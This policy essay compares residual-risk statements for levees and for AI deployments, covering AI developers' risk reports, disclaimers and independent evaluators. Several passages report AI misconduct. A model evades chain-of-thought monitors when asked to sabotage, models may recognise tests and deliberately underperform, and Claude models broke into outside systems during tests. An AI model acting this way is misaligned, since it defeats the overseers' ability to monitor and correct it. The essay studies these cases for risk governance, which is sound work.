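Measurement is the other large difference, although levees are less well understood than flood records suggest. Hydrologists can use decades of readings to estimate how often a river reaches a given height, but the risk behind a levee also depends on whether it will hold. The Infrastructure Report Card (2025) says that nobody has assessed nearly two-thirds of the levees in the US national database for the risk they pose to the communities behind them.

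AI developers have much shorter records, and their models change often. They can repeat a test many times, but showing that failures are rare takes many trials. If 3,000 independent trials produced no failures, developers could claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. That estimate would apply only to similar tasks, the same model and safeguards, and the same methods of attack.

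## Stating the residual risk of an AI deployment

The risk of an AI system depends on how much people use it as well as how often it fails, so even a well-measured failure rate is not enough to determine the risk. Unlike a levee, which holds back one river, a popular chatbot handles billions of conversations a week, and its developer can multiply that number without changing the model or its safeguards.

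### The quantity to state

For one year of use, the expected harm is

N × p × m × h + q × H.

N is the number of sessions in the year, and p is the chance that a session contains a dangerous event, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or a harmful action that the model takes on its own initiative. The chance that the safeguards miss such an event is m, and h is the average harm from a missed event. The second part of the formula covers a single failure that affects all users at once, where q is the yearly chance of that failure and H is the harm it would do.

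Only harm that the AI adds belongs in h, since a fraudster might have sent the same emails without it. The *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tries to make this distinction by looking at how much faster, wider or deeper AI made each abuser's operation.

Suppose one session in 100,000 contains a dangerous event, and the safeguards miss one such event in 10,000. That makes one serious miss per billion sessions. Assume also that each user has ten sessions a week. The two user numbers in the table are OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT in 2023 and September 2026, but the rates are invented and do not describe ChatGPT.

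| Weekly users | Share of dangerous events missed | Serious misses a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1.2 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 12 |
| 1.2 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1.2 |

In the last row, the safeguards are ten times better than at the start, but use has grown twelvefold, so there are slightly more serious misses. Tenfold growth would likewise have cancelled the benefit of the levee in the invented town. The risk per session has still fallen by 90%, and twelve times as many people benefit from the chatbot, so the growth may well be worth it.

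Building more houses behind a levee increases the damage from a single flood, while adding users to an AI system mostly makes separate failures more frequent. A developer whose system has twelve misses a week can therefore learn from them if somebody is counting, but a town may wait a century for the first flood it can learn from.

The second part of the formula behaves more like a levee. Suppose a faulty update switches off the safeguards for all 1.2 billion users for a day. In about 1.7 billion sessions that day, about 17,000 dangerous events get through. The original safeguards would take 27 years to miss that many, and the improved ones 275 years. If such a day comes once a decade on average, it adds about 1,700 misses a year to the 62 that the improved safeguards let through in normal use. A second, independent safeguard that kept working on that day would reduce the total far more than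 improving the existing ones again, which would barely change it.

Anthropic had a failure of this kind, though it did not affect the general public. The company uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. According to a Russian news report, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a setting meant only for Anthropic's staff had switched off the filters and the logging.

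Anthropic later used one of its models to search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and the company found no clear malicious use. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, so a gap of the same length in a public product would probably have been more dangerous. Nobody could have found this gap by counting misses in the monitoring logs, because the setting that let dangerous requests through also stopped the system from recording them. Anthropic concluded that other problems it does not know about are now more likely.

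### What developers publish now

Companies in older safety-critical industries often have to write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AI developers have begun to publish similar arguments in risk reports and in system cards, which describe a model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards.

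Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the most detailed. It covers three ways AI could cause a catastrophe: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical or biological weapons. Misalignment here means a model does something that a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable.

Anthropic's formula for misalignment risk is much like the first part of the one above. It multiplies the chance that a kind of misalignment occurs by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that nobody prevents. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, lists the value Anthropic gives each factor.

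| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, in a broad range of situations | Very low | Not stated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

Ratings such as "low" are hard to multiply. If "low" means 1%, two low factors give 1 in 10,000, but if it means 20%, they give 1 in 25. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi makes the more basic complaint that the formula is true by definition and that he does not know how anyone would do the calculation. The formula with N and p is also true by definition. It does not produce an estimate by itself, but it shows which figures a developer would need to supply.

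Anthropic says less about the amount of use. It argues that outside customers probably use the relevant models less, and more conservatively, than its own staff do, and so add less risk. It doesn't give the size of either group, and the argument could become outdated if customers started to use the models more.

Both the verdicts and what they cover have changed over the past year. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues gave the first in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave others in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview, and in the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* contains the corresponding verdict on GPT-6 Astra, released in September.

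| Source | Verdict | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, October 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" | Misaligned actions by models in use in summer 2025 that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for earlier models | Misalignment of Mythos Preview, leaving out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | "very low" | Alignment risk from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
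| Anthropic, August 2026 | "low" | Catastrophic harm from misalignment of the company's models as of 15 July |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" | Release of Astra, judged by OpenAI's own framework |

According to the report, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in August because it had become less certain, even though its argument still pointed to "very low". A reader who sees only the rating cannot tell whether the danger or the uncertainty increased. The two ratings are also easy to confuse. The summary of the June system card originally gave the risk as "low" while the body gave it as "very low", and Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June.

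Some risk assessments depend on earlier ones. In its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic noted that it had rated Fable 5 as very low risk and that the new model showed no new concerning alignment properties. Three weeks later, Anthropic gave the "low" rating to a group of models that included Mythos 5. The group also included a more capable internal model, so Anthropic had not necessarily changed its mind about Fable 5. But anyone relying on the Opus 5 card would have to work out whether Fable 5's earlier rating still held.

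The August report has something like an expiry date. It covers the models that existed on 15 July, and Anthropic intends to issue a new report every three to six months. But reporting at fixed intervals would not have caught the missing filters. The February report had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic retroactively raised its rating for existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

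OpenAI mostly compares each model with its predecessor. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement matters, but the total number of such events would still rise if people used Astra more than twice as much as Sol. The overview does not give the rate of such events, the expected level of use, or a date or event after which the assessment would no longer apply.

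The overview describes one weakness more openly. OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem. OpenAI found that Astra can control this text better than Sol could, and can sometimes evade internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. In the formula, this means one of the safeguards behind m is weaker. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to break safety restrictions, which would lower p, but the overview does not give the net effect.

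The unit of use can change as well. On 29 September, less than four weeks after the release, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by the model. Such agents do not have sessions in the ordinary sense, so a risk stated per session would no longer fit how people use the model. Adding the appendix was the right response to this new form of exposure.

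European rules come closer to requiring a full statement. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risks until they judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. They must test the systems against probabilistic thresholds set in advance, but they choose the thresholds and do not have to publish the remaining probability. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words. They also commit to describing foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. This is an expiry condition, but companies write it for the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

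OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to meet its Californian and European duties. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models under the EU rules. It must also revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. An integration, such as access to a company's email, is a form of exposure, but a twelvefold rise in users of an unchanged product would be harder to fit under either condition.

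Anthropic has also had to describe its risks to investors, in the filing for its planned share offering. TRT Haber's *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja* reports that the company warned them that people can get past its safeguards and that insurers may be unwilling to cover catastrophic events. Kommersant's *Anthropic нагоняет страху* adds that Anthropic describes the listed risks as only examples. Such a filing is better than a risk report for naming unpleasant consequences, because a company may be sued over those it omits. But a list of possible harms without likelihoods is as hard to act on as a single reassuring word.

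### Whether disclaimers change reliance

Most users never open a system card. They see a short notice that the chatbot can make mistakes, which is about as specific as California's letter to property owners behind levees. Researchers have tested how such notices affect people's trust in individual answers.

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from an invented AI search engine. When the answers included doubt in the first person, as in the title, people agreed with them less and got more questions right. Impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

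A general warning can make people reject good advice along with bad. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) asked 400 people either to answer logic questions from an American law school entrance test or to estimate quantities in pictures. Participants answered each question alone, then again after seeing an AI's advice. The advice came with one of three aids, one of which was a disclaimer. The aids made people less likely to follow wrong advice but generally no better at choosing which advice to follow. People sometimes became more confident after choosing badly.

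Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, getting all of the 80 easy ones right and half of the 20 hard ones. A user who follows every answer gets 90 right. Without the assistant, she would get 70% right on both easy and hard questions. If a disclaimer leads her to reject 20 answers at random and answer those questions herself, she gets 86 right on average, fewer than if she had ignored it. If the disclaimer identifies the hard questions and she rejects only those answers, she gets 94 right.

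Both experiments measured reliance within a single sitting, on errors common enough to plant in a questionnaire, so they cannot show whether anyone would keep a backup plan for a failure that might come years later. Burro and colleagues' Italian participants lost their extra concern about disasters within two months, so a notice that people read once when they sign up probably has little lasting effect.

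### What an honest statement would contain

The developer of the chatbot in the worked case, with 1.2 billion users and the original safeguards, could publish something like this:

> This estimate covers serious help with fraud, cyberattacks or violence that gets past the safeguards on our chat assistant. It leaves out wrong answers, agents that act without a person approving each step, and copies of the model that other companies run. At the present 12 billion sessions a week, we expect about 12 cases a week, though the true number could be anywhere from 1 to 120. Most would cost the victims money, and the worst could kill people. We also think there is a 1 in 10 chance each year of a fault that switches off the safeguards for everyone for a day, which would let through about 17,000 more cases. The estimate lapses on 31 March, or sooner if use passes 15 billion sessions a week, if we give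 the assistant new tools, or if we find that a safeguard has not been running. Businesses that use the assistant should have a person approve payments and changes to access rights, and should be able to work for a week without it.

A statement of residual risk should begin with what the estimate leaves out, because readers cannot guess it. Anthropic explains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that the policy concentrates on catastrophic risks and that other documents deal with the rest. That division is reasonable, but someone who hears only that the company rates a risk as "low" may assume that the rating covers fraud or bad medical advice. Thezvi thinks it odd that the August report leaves cyberattacks out of its main threat models. He is also unconvinced by its claim that eight listed pathways cover the ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe, because showing that those eight are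 unlikely reveals little about any that were missed.

The statement needs to give the likelihood as a total as well as a rate. "One in a billion" and "12 a week" describe the same safeguards, but the first sounds like no risk at all. Neither figure is much use to a single business, which needs to know the chance of a serious miss in its own sessions. A firm whose 10,000 employees each have 50 sessions a week has 26 million sessions a year. At one miss per billion, its chance of a serious miss is about 2.6% a year, or 23% over ten years if nothing changes. Dutch flood policy similarly considers both the risk to one resident and the risk that many die at once.

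Stating the level of use lets outsiders update the estimate. If the number of sessions doubles and nothing else changes, they can double the estimate of 12. Stating the level of use also commits the developer to a usage figure that others can compare with its announcements to customers and investors.

A statement of residual risk needs to include the worst case as well as the average, because they require different preparations. Similarly, a household needs to know how deep a flood could be as well as how likely it is. A business that knows only the average number of misses may prepare for a few bad outputs but have no plan for a day when it must switch the assistant off.

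An expiry date alone is not enough for an estimate about a product that can change in a week. The triggers in the example correspond to parts of the formula. More sessions raise N, new tools can raise both p and h, and a safeguard that has not been running makes m far higher than the estimate assumed. When a trigger occurs, the developer should withdraw the old figure even without a new one, because an outdated estimate can mislead in the same way as the design standard for the New Orleans levees.

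The statement should also lapse when the developer changes its definitions. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons previously covered models that significantly help an attacker. The August version covers models that can functionally replace scarce human expertise. There may be good reasons for the narrower wording, but a model that stays below the new threshold might have crossed the old one. The developer could report its result under both definitions for at least one edition.

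The advice at the end of the statement depends on who is reading. Flood warnings worked best when they came with a duty or reached people who could still choose another house, so a business should see the statement before it signs a contract or gives an AI agent access to its systems. It can then keep its own checks and occasionally test them with planted errors. An ordinary user can do little about a stranger who uses the same chatbot for fraud. The statement of that risk is mainly useful to regulators, banks and others who can prepare for it, and telling every user to "be careful" would only add another notice for them to ignore.

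### Unknown rates

A developer could object that nobody knows p or m well enough to publish a number. Direct testing cannot establish a rate of one in a billion, because that would take about 3 billion trials without a failure.

Estimating the two factors separately is far more practical. Testers could support a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 by making about 30,000 attempts to get past the safeguards, if the safeguards stopped every one. If dangerous events occur once in 100,000 sessions, a random sample of 10 million real sessions would contain about 100 of them, enough to estimate their frequency to within about 20%. Developers already review records on this scale. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes searching roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems.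 A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged. The search found four incidents, all already known.

The incident rate also depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. That search found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about 1 in 120 million, but most of those transcripts came from settings in which a break-in was never likely. Anthropic had first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a hacking test, and found three incidents, or 1 in 47,000. This rate, more than 2,500 times the other, is the better guide to what may happen when a model that is trying to hack something gets online by mistake. The lower rate is closer to an average over everything the company runs. Neither rate applies directly to the public, because the models in the four incidents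 ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models.

Multiplying p by m also assumes that the tests resemble real attempts. Skilled attackers may succeed more often than testers do, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has warned its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe and could deliberately underperform in them. These problems justify a wide range around the estimate. A developer that cannot say whether to expect one miss a week or a thousand also has no grounds for using the word "low".

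For some dangers, such as a model that hides its aims from everyone who tests it, there may be no useful data. An honest statement can still give the developer's judgement, label it as such, and name the evidence that would change it. For the second part of the formula, the most useful thing to state may be how long a fault could last before anybody noticed. Anthropic's missing filters, for example, went unnoticed for eleven months.

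### Help to attackers

Some details would help people misuse a model, such as a list of questions that get past a filter or the name of a platform where the filter is not running. The proposed statement contains neither. An attacker who learned that the safeguards miss about one dangerous event in 10,000 would have a rough idea of how many attempts to make, but could find that out by trying. OpenAI has already reported, without publishing a method, that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors.

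The case for secrecy is stronger for biological weapons, where a single success could kill many people. A developer could publish a wider range for that risk and give the details to a regulator. It should then tell readers that it has withheld something and whether the missing material affects the conclusion. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and had the right to disclose both facts about any redactions.

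Secrecy also has drawbacks. Anthropic let Mythos 5 read internal documents and comment on the August report, and published the comments. The model wrote that the report was mostly candid, but that leaving out the most informative incident entirely had made the public record poorer. Readers cannot judge an omission like that for themselves, whatever weight a model's opinion deserves.

### False precision

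A precise number can make a guess look like a measurement. "12.4 misses a week" is far too precise when the true figure could be as low as 1 or as high as 120, and some readers will remember the 12 and forget the range. Whoever writes the statement should therefore round the estimate to one significant figure or a power of ten, give the range in the same sentence, and explain which parts come from data.

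Words have the same fault, but it is harder to see. People behind Dutch dikes who agreed that the chance of a flood was low had very different numbers in mind, and experts can disagree in the same way. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. By November, METR had reviewed the August report and agreed that the risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. When neither side gives a figure, outsiders can follow such a disagreement only roughly.

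A numerical estimate also lets the public see when a developer is wrong. If a developer expects between 1 and 120 serious misses a week and investigators find 2,000 in a month, everyone can see that the estimate was too low and by how much. If the developer had only called the risk "low", no count of incidents could refute the claim, because the developer could always reply that it had meant a larger number.

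## Who should state residual risk: the builder or an independent party

A developer that publishes a residual risk estimate is judging its own work, but it also knows that work better than anyone else. Residents can't benefit from that knowledge if the builder keeps it to itself, as the Army Corps of Engineers' New Orleans office apparently did before Katrina.

Builders usually gain from reassurance, which helps sell houses behind a levee and subscriptions to a chatbot. But customers, investors and courts can hold a builder to what it says, and the builder can repair the faults it admits. An independent party has less to gain from a comforting figure, but it sees only what the builder shows it, rarely pays for the damage if it is wrong, and may depend on the builder for its fee.

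### Certifying American levees

An engineer certifies an American levee before FEMA accredits it, but both steps provide less assurance than residents might think. The federal rules in eCFR's *Identification and Mapping of Special Hazard Areas* define certifying a levee's structure as stating that its design follows sound engineering practice and is meant to protect against the 100-year flood. Under these rules, certification does not guarantee performance.

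FEMA then checks that the owner has sent all the required documents. FEMA's *Guidance for Reviewing Levee Accreditation Submittals* (2010) says this is not a technical review and is not meant to determine how the levee will perform in a flood. Staff can look more closely if the data conflict. If the owner of an accredited levee cannot produce the paperwork when FEMA redraws the map, the levee may become "provisionally accredited", according to FEMA's *Information for Cooperating Technical Partners, Engineers, Surveyors and Contractors*.

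Engineers want to promise even less. In *FEMA Levee Certification*, the National Society of Professional Engineers asks FEMA to remove the words "certify" and "accreditation" from the rule. It argues that courts have treated certifications as guarantees, so insurers charge engineers too much for liability cover or refuse it. The society represents the people who would be sued, but it fairly points out that an engineer who approves a levee this year cannot make the owner maintain it next year.

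The engineer therefore vouches for the design and analysis, FEMA confirms that the file is complete, and the owner maintains the levee. None of them has to tell a household how likely the levee is to fail. The mayor of West Monroe took comfort in knowing that his town's levees were "sound", but FEMA's check could not support so strong a claim.

### Agencies that judge their own defences

In California's Central Valley, local agencies maintain most of the main levees, but the California Department of Water Resources maintains about 300 miles. Each year the department also inspects the local agencies' work, publishes the results, and sends warning letters to property owners. For its own 300 miles, it is therefore warning people about levees it maintains. The legislature wrote the letter's key sentence, so the department has little room to soften the warning. But the letter need not include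 the inspection results, so an owner has to look up the levee's condition separately.

Dutch dike managers assess their own dikes, and a national inspectorate reports the results. The managers gave most of their own segments a failing grade, though they might have been expected to be lenient. This may be partly because others pay most of the cost of strengthening a dike, so a bad verdict can bring in a lot of outside funding. By contrast, an American levee owner who admits a fault may have to pay for much of the repair, while the residents have to buy flood insurance.

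What the assessor gains from each verdict may therefore matter more than whether it is an insider. The Dutch arrangement could even make managers too pessimistic. The inspectorate's remark that dikes often prove stronger after more detailed calculations is consistent with this, but cautious early calculations would produce the same pattern.

### When a firm chooses its auditor

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements.

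Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Under the new one they reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it does not separate the effect of the fee's source from the other changes. Repeating the measurements may have been essential, and levee breaches and rare AI failures are much harder to measure repeatedly than chimney smoke.

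A biased auditor's approval is only weak evidence that a safety statement is sound. Suppose one in ten statements understates the risk. An independent auditor refuses to endorse 80% of these, while an auditor who wants repeat business refuses only 20%. Both endorse every sound statement. The chance that an endorsed statement understates the risk is then about 2% with the independent auditor and about 8% with the other, compared with 10% without an audit.

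Readers who cannot tell the two auditors apart may become equally less careful whichever one endorses a system. An audit can have its own levee effect, as when a business stops checking an AI system's work because somebody else has apparently checked it.

### Private flood scores

American house hunters can compare the official flood maps with flood scores from First Street. In *The Impact of Climate Risk Disclosure on Housing Search and Buying Dynamics*, an early version of their Redfin study, Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues (2023) report that First Street finds about 1.7 times as many properties at risk from a 100-year flood as FEMA's maps do. First Street also counts flooding from heavy rain and covers places that FEMA has not mapped, so the difference does not mean that FEMA has underestimated the same floods by that much.

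Fairweather and colleagues also argue that local politicians and businesses influence FEMA's maps because they have to agree to the maps, whereas local lobbying does not affect First Street's models. But First Street reaches most buyers through property websites, and people can lobby those websites.

In November 2025, Zillow, the largest American property website, removed First Street's climate risk scores from all its listings and linked to First Street's site instead. *Zillow Removes Climate Risk Scores From Home Listings* (Brown, 2025) reported that estate agents had complained of lost sales and that some homeowners had found no way to challenge their scores. The California Regional Multiple Listing Service, a property database that brokers and agents fund, had also complained to Zillow, which relies on such databases for its listings.

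Real Estate News' *Why did Zillow remove climate data from its home listings?* (2025) reports that Zillow said it was complying with the varying requirements of listing services, while the Californian service said it had not changed its rules. The service's chief executive, Art Carter, confirmed that it had asked Redfin and two other websites to remove flood predictions and flood maps from the service's listings. So there is good evidence of pressure from the people who sell homes, although Zillow has not said that it gave in to that pressure.

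The Redfin trial helps explain the pressure. Fairweather and colleagues estimate that the scores took $57 million off the prices of 8,150 high-risk homes, or about $7,000 per home, and added about $100 million to the prices of 186,000 low-risk homes, or about $540 per home. Sellers have a much stronger reason to complain about losing $7,000 than to defend a gain of $540. No seller complained during the trial, but sellers could not see the scores.

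Carter objected that some homes had a very high predicted chance of flooding despite decades without a flood. One home's dry record proves little. A house with a 5% chance of flooding each year has a 21% chance of staying dry for thirty years, and a house behind a levee may stay dry for a century and then flood deeply. At a 20% annual chance, though, thirty dry years would be very unlikely. The fair test is to compare predictions with actual floods across thousands of homes. Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Deleting Home Climate Risk Scores Reveals Limits of Data* (2025) calls such scores a big improvement on outdated official maps but "far from perfect".

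Redfin kept the scores but lets sellers ask it to remove any they consider inaccurate. Sellers will rarely complain that a score is too low, so this process will mostly remove errors that overstate risk. Removing a score could also mislead buyers who take its absence as a sign of safety, as homeowners outside the official flood zone seem to do with a missing label. A better process would let buyers and neighbours challenge scores too, and replace wrong scores with corrected ones.

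These events show that the choice of source affects which warnings reach people, but not whether people believe a warning more when it comes from an independent party, because Redfin showed everyone in its treatment group the same source. Researchers could test this by showing buyers the same flood estimate, randomly attributed to the seller, FEMA or First Street.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

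In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that called for companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the accord and notes that nobody had settled who would pay these evaluators, how much they would see, or whom they would report to.

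Anthropic has gone further in giving access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. METR had already seen unredacted internal documents, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key staff for its 2025 review of Anthropic's first risk report. It has also shown that it will withhold its endorsement, as it did for the February 2026 report's conclusion on automated research.

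In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that a team of six cannot audit a company like Anthropic and will spend most of its time keeping up with the company's documents. He would still rather have the team there than not.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises more doubt about independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they judge or depend on it financially. Accenture is probably large enough to do without Anthropic's fees, but a company that helps sell a product has reason to want it to look safe. A group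 of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

OpenAI chose four organisations and named them on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms that Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI and Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

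| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request the removal of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks | One report, with nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
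| METR | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Terms less fully described |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings; its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to a narrower assessment than METR proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

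The ban on discussing internal models matters because one of the models in the July attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release. Under its present terms, Transluce could not tell the public what it found in such a model. It will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on them, but the terms Transluce describes do not require it to publish them.

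Evaluators may miss even more because of limits on talking to staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

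An evaluator who could talk only to selected people might also have missed the early signs of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's own leaders did not know how significant those signs were. CNBC also reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, and that two of them believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says the employees broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

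Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Transluce will list the access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it. These rights are valuable because they let readers tell whether an evaluator looked and found nothing or was unable to look.

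Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants evaluators to give it time to fix problems before they publish. This delay is sensible when attackers could exploit a weakness. But the company's published risk estimate may be too low until the problem is fixed. An evaluator could announce immediately that the estimate no longer holds and publish the details later.

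### Money and the next invitation

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI provides its computing power and office space. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months this year, so it has money for work that no developer has commissioned. Refusing fees removes the conflict of interest in the Gujarat trial, but an evaluator can also depend on a company to invite it back. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not yet agreed the details, so Transluce could lose that work if it annoys OpenAI.

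Assigning evaluators at random, as in Gujarat, would be difficult in a field this small. People who know enough to find faults have often learned by working with the developers. Apollo, for example, had already tested OpenAI's methods in several joint studies. Developers could at least pay into a common fund run by someone else and agree to multi-year terms that they cannot end because of an unwelcome report.

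A government institute doesn't need a fee from the developer, but it may still need the developer's cooperation. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has tested OpenAI's models under arrangements with the company. Governments can also have their own reasons to reassure people, especially if they are promoting the industry. The Army Corps of Engineers, a public body with no product to sell, did not publicize the residual risk behind its levees.

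Courts can demand evidence that a company would rather not share. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit comes after the harm, but the prospect of one gives a developer a reason to be truthful that a voluntary accord does not.

### Splitting the work between three parties

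Since nobody is both fully informed and disinterested, one solution is to split the statement. The builder would state how often its protection fails, another party would state the exposure, and a third would check both.

This suits levees fairly well. The owner knows the condition of the bank but does not control how many houses the town approves. Anyone can count the houses from aerial photographs, and an insurer or national mapping agency could do so without gaining from the town's growth. An inspectorate could then check the whole calculation.

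AI is harder, because only the developer can count the sessions on its own computers. But outsiders know other things about exposure. A hospital knows whether its staff could work for a week without the assistant, and a bank knows which payments an AI agent can approve. The developer should therefore report how much the system is used, and regulators should ask hospitals, banks and other large users what would happen if it failed.

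When different parties supply the miss rate and the number of sessions, the estimate can also be wrong even if both figures are accurate, because they may cover different kinds of use. The worked estimate of 12 serious misses a week was calculated by multiplying one miss per billion sessions by 12 billion weekly sessions. Suppose the developer measured that rate only in ordinary chat, while another party counted sessions of every kind. If 2 billion of those sessions involve agents that can use other software, and the safeguards miss 20 serious events per billion such sessions, the true total is 10 misses in chat plus 40 in agent sessions, or 50 a week.

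The checker therefore needs to examine how the figures fit together and whether the safeguards are running. A checker that tested only Anthropic's biological weapons filters could have confirmed that they worked well, even during the eleven months when they were switched off on the feedback platforms. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar point about the Hugging Face attack. Tests of a finished model could not have caught it, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

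One party must also take responsibility for stating the total residual risk. If each party vouches only for its own part, the result will resemble American levee accreditation, where residents get three careful disclaimers but no estimate of their risk. The builder is the best choice because it has the most information and can change the system. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a compatible arrangement, in which developers make specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them.

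The checker's estimate should appear beside the builder's wherever the two differ. If the builder refused to provide something the checker needed, that refusal should also appear next to the figure. The checker should not endorse a total it could not reproduce.
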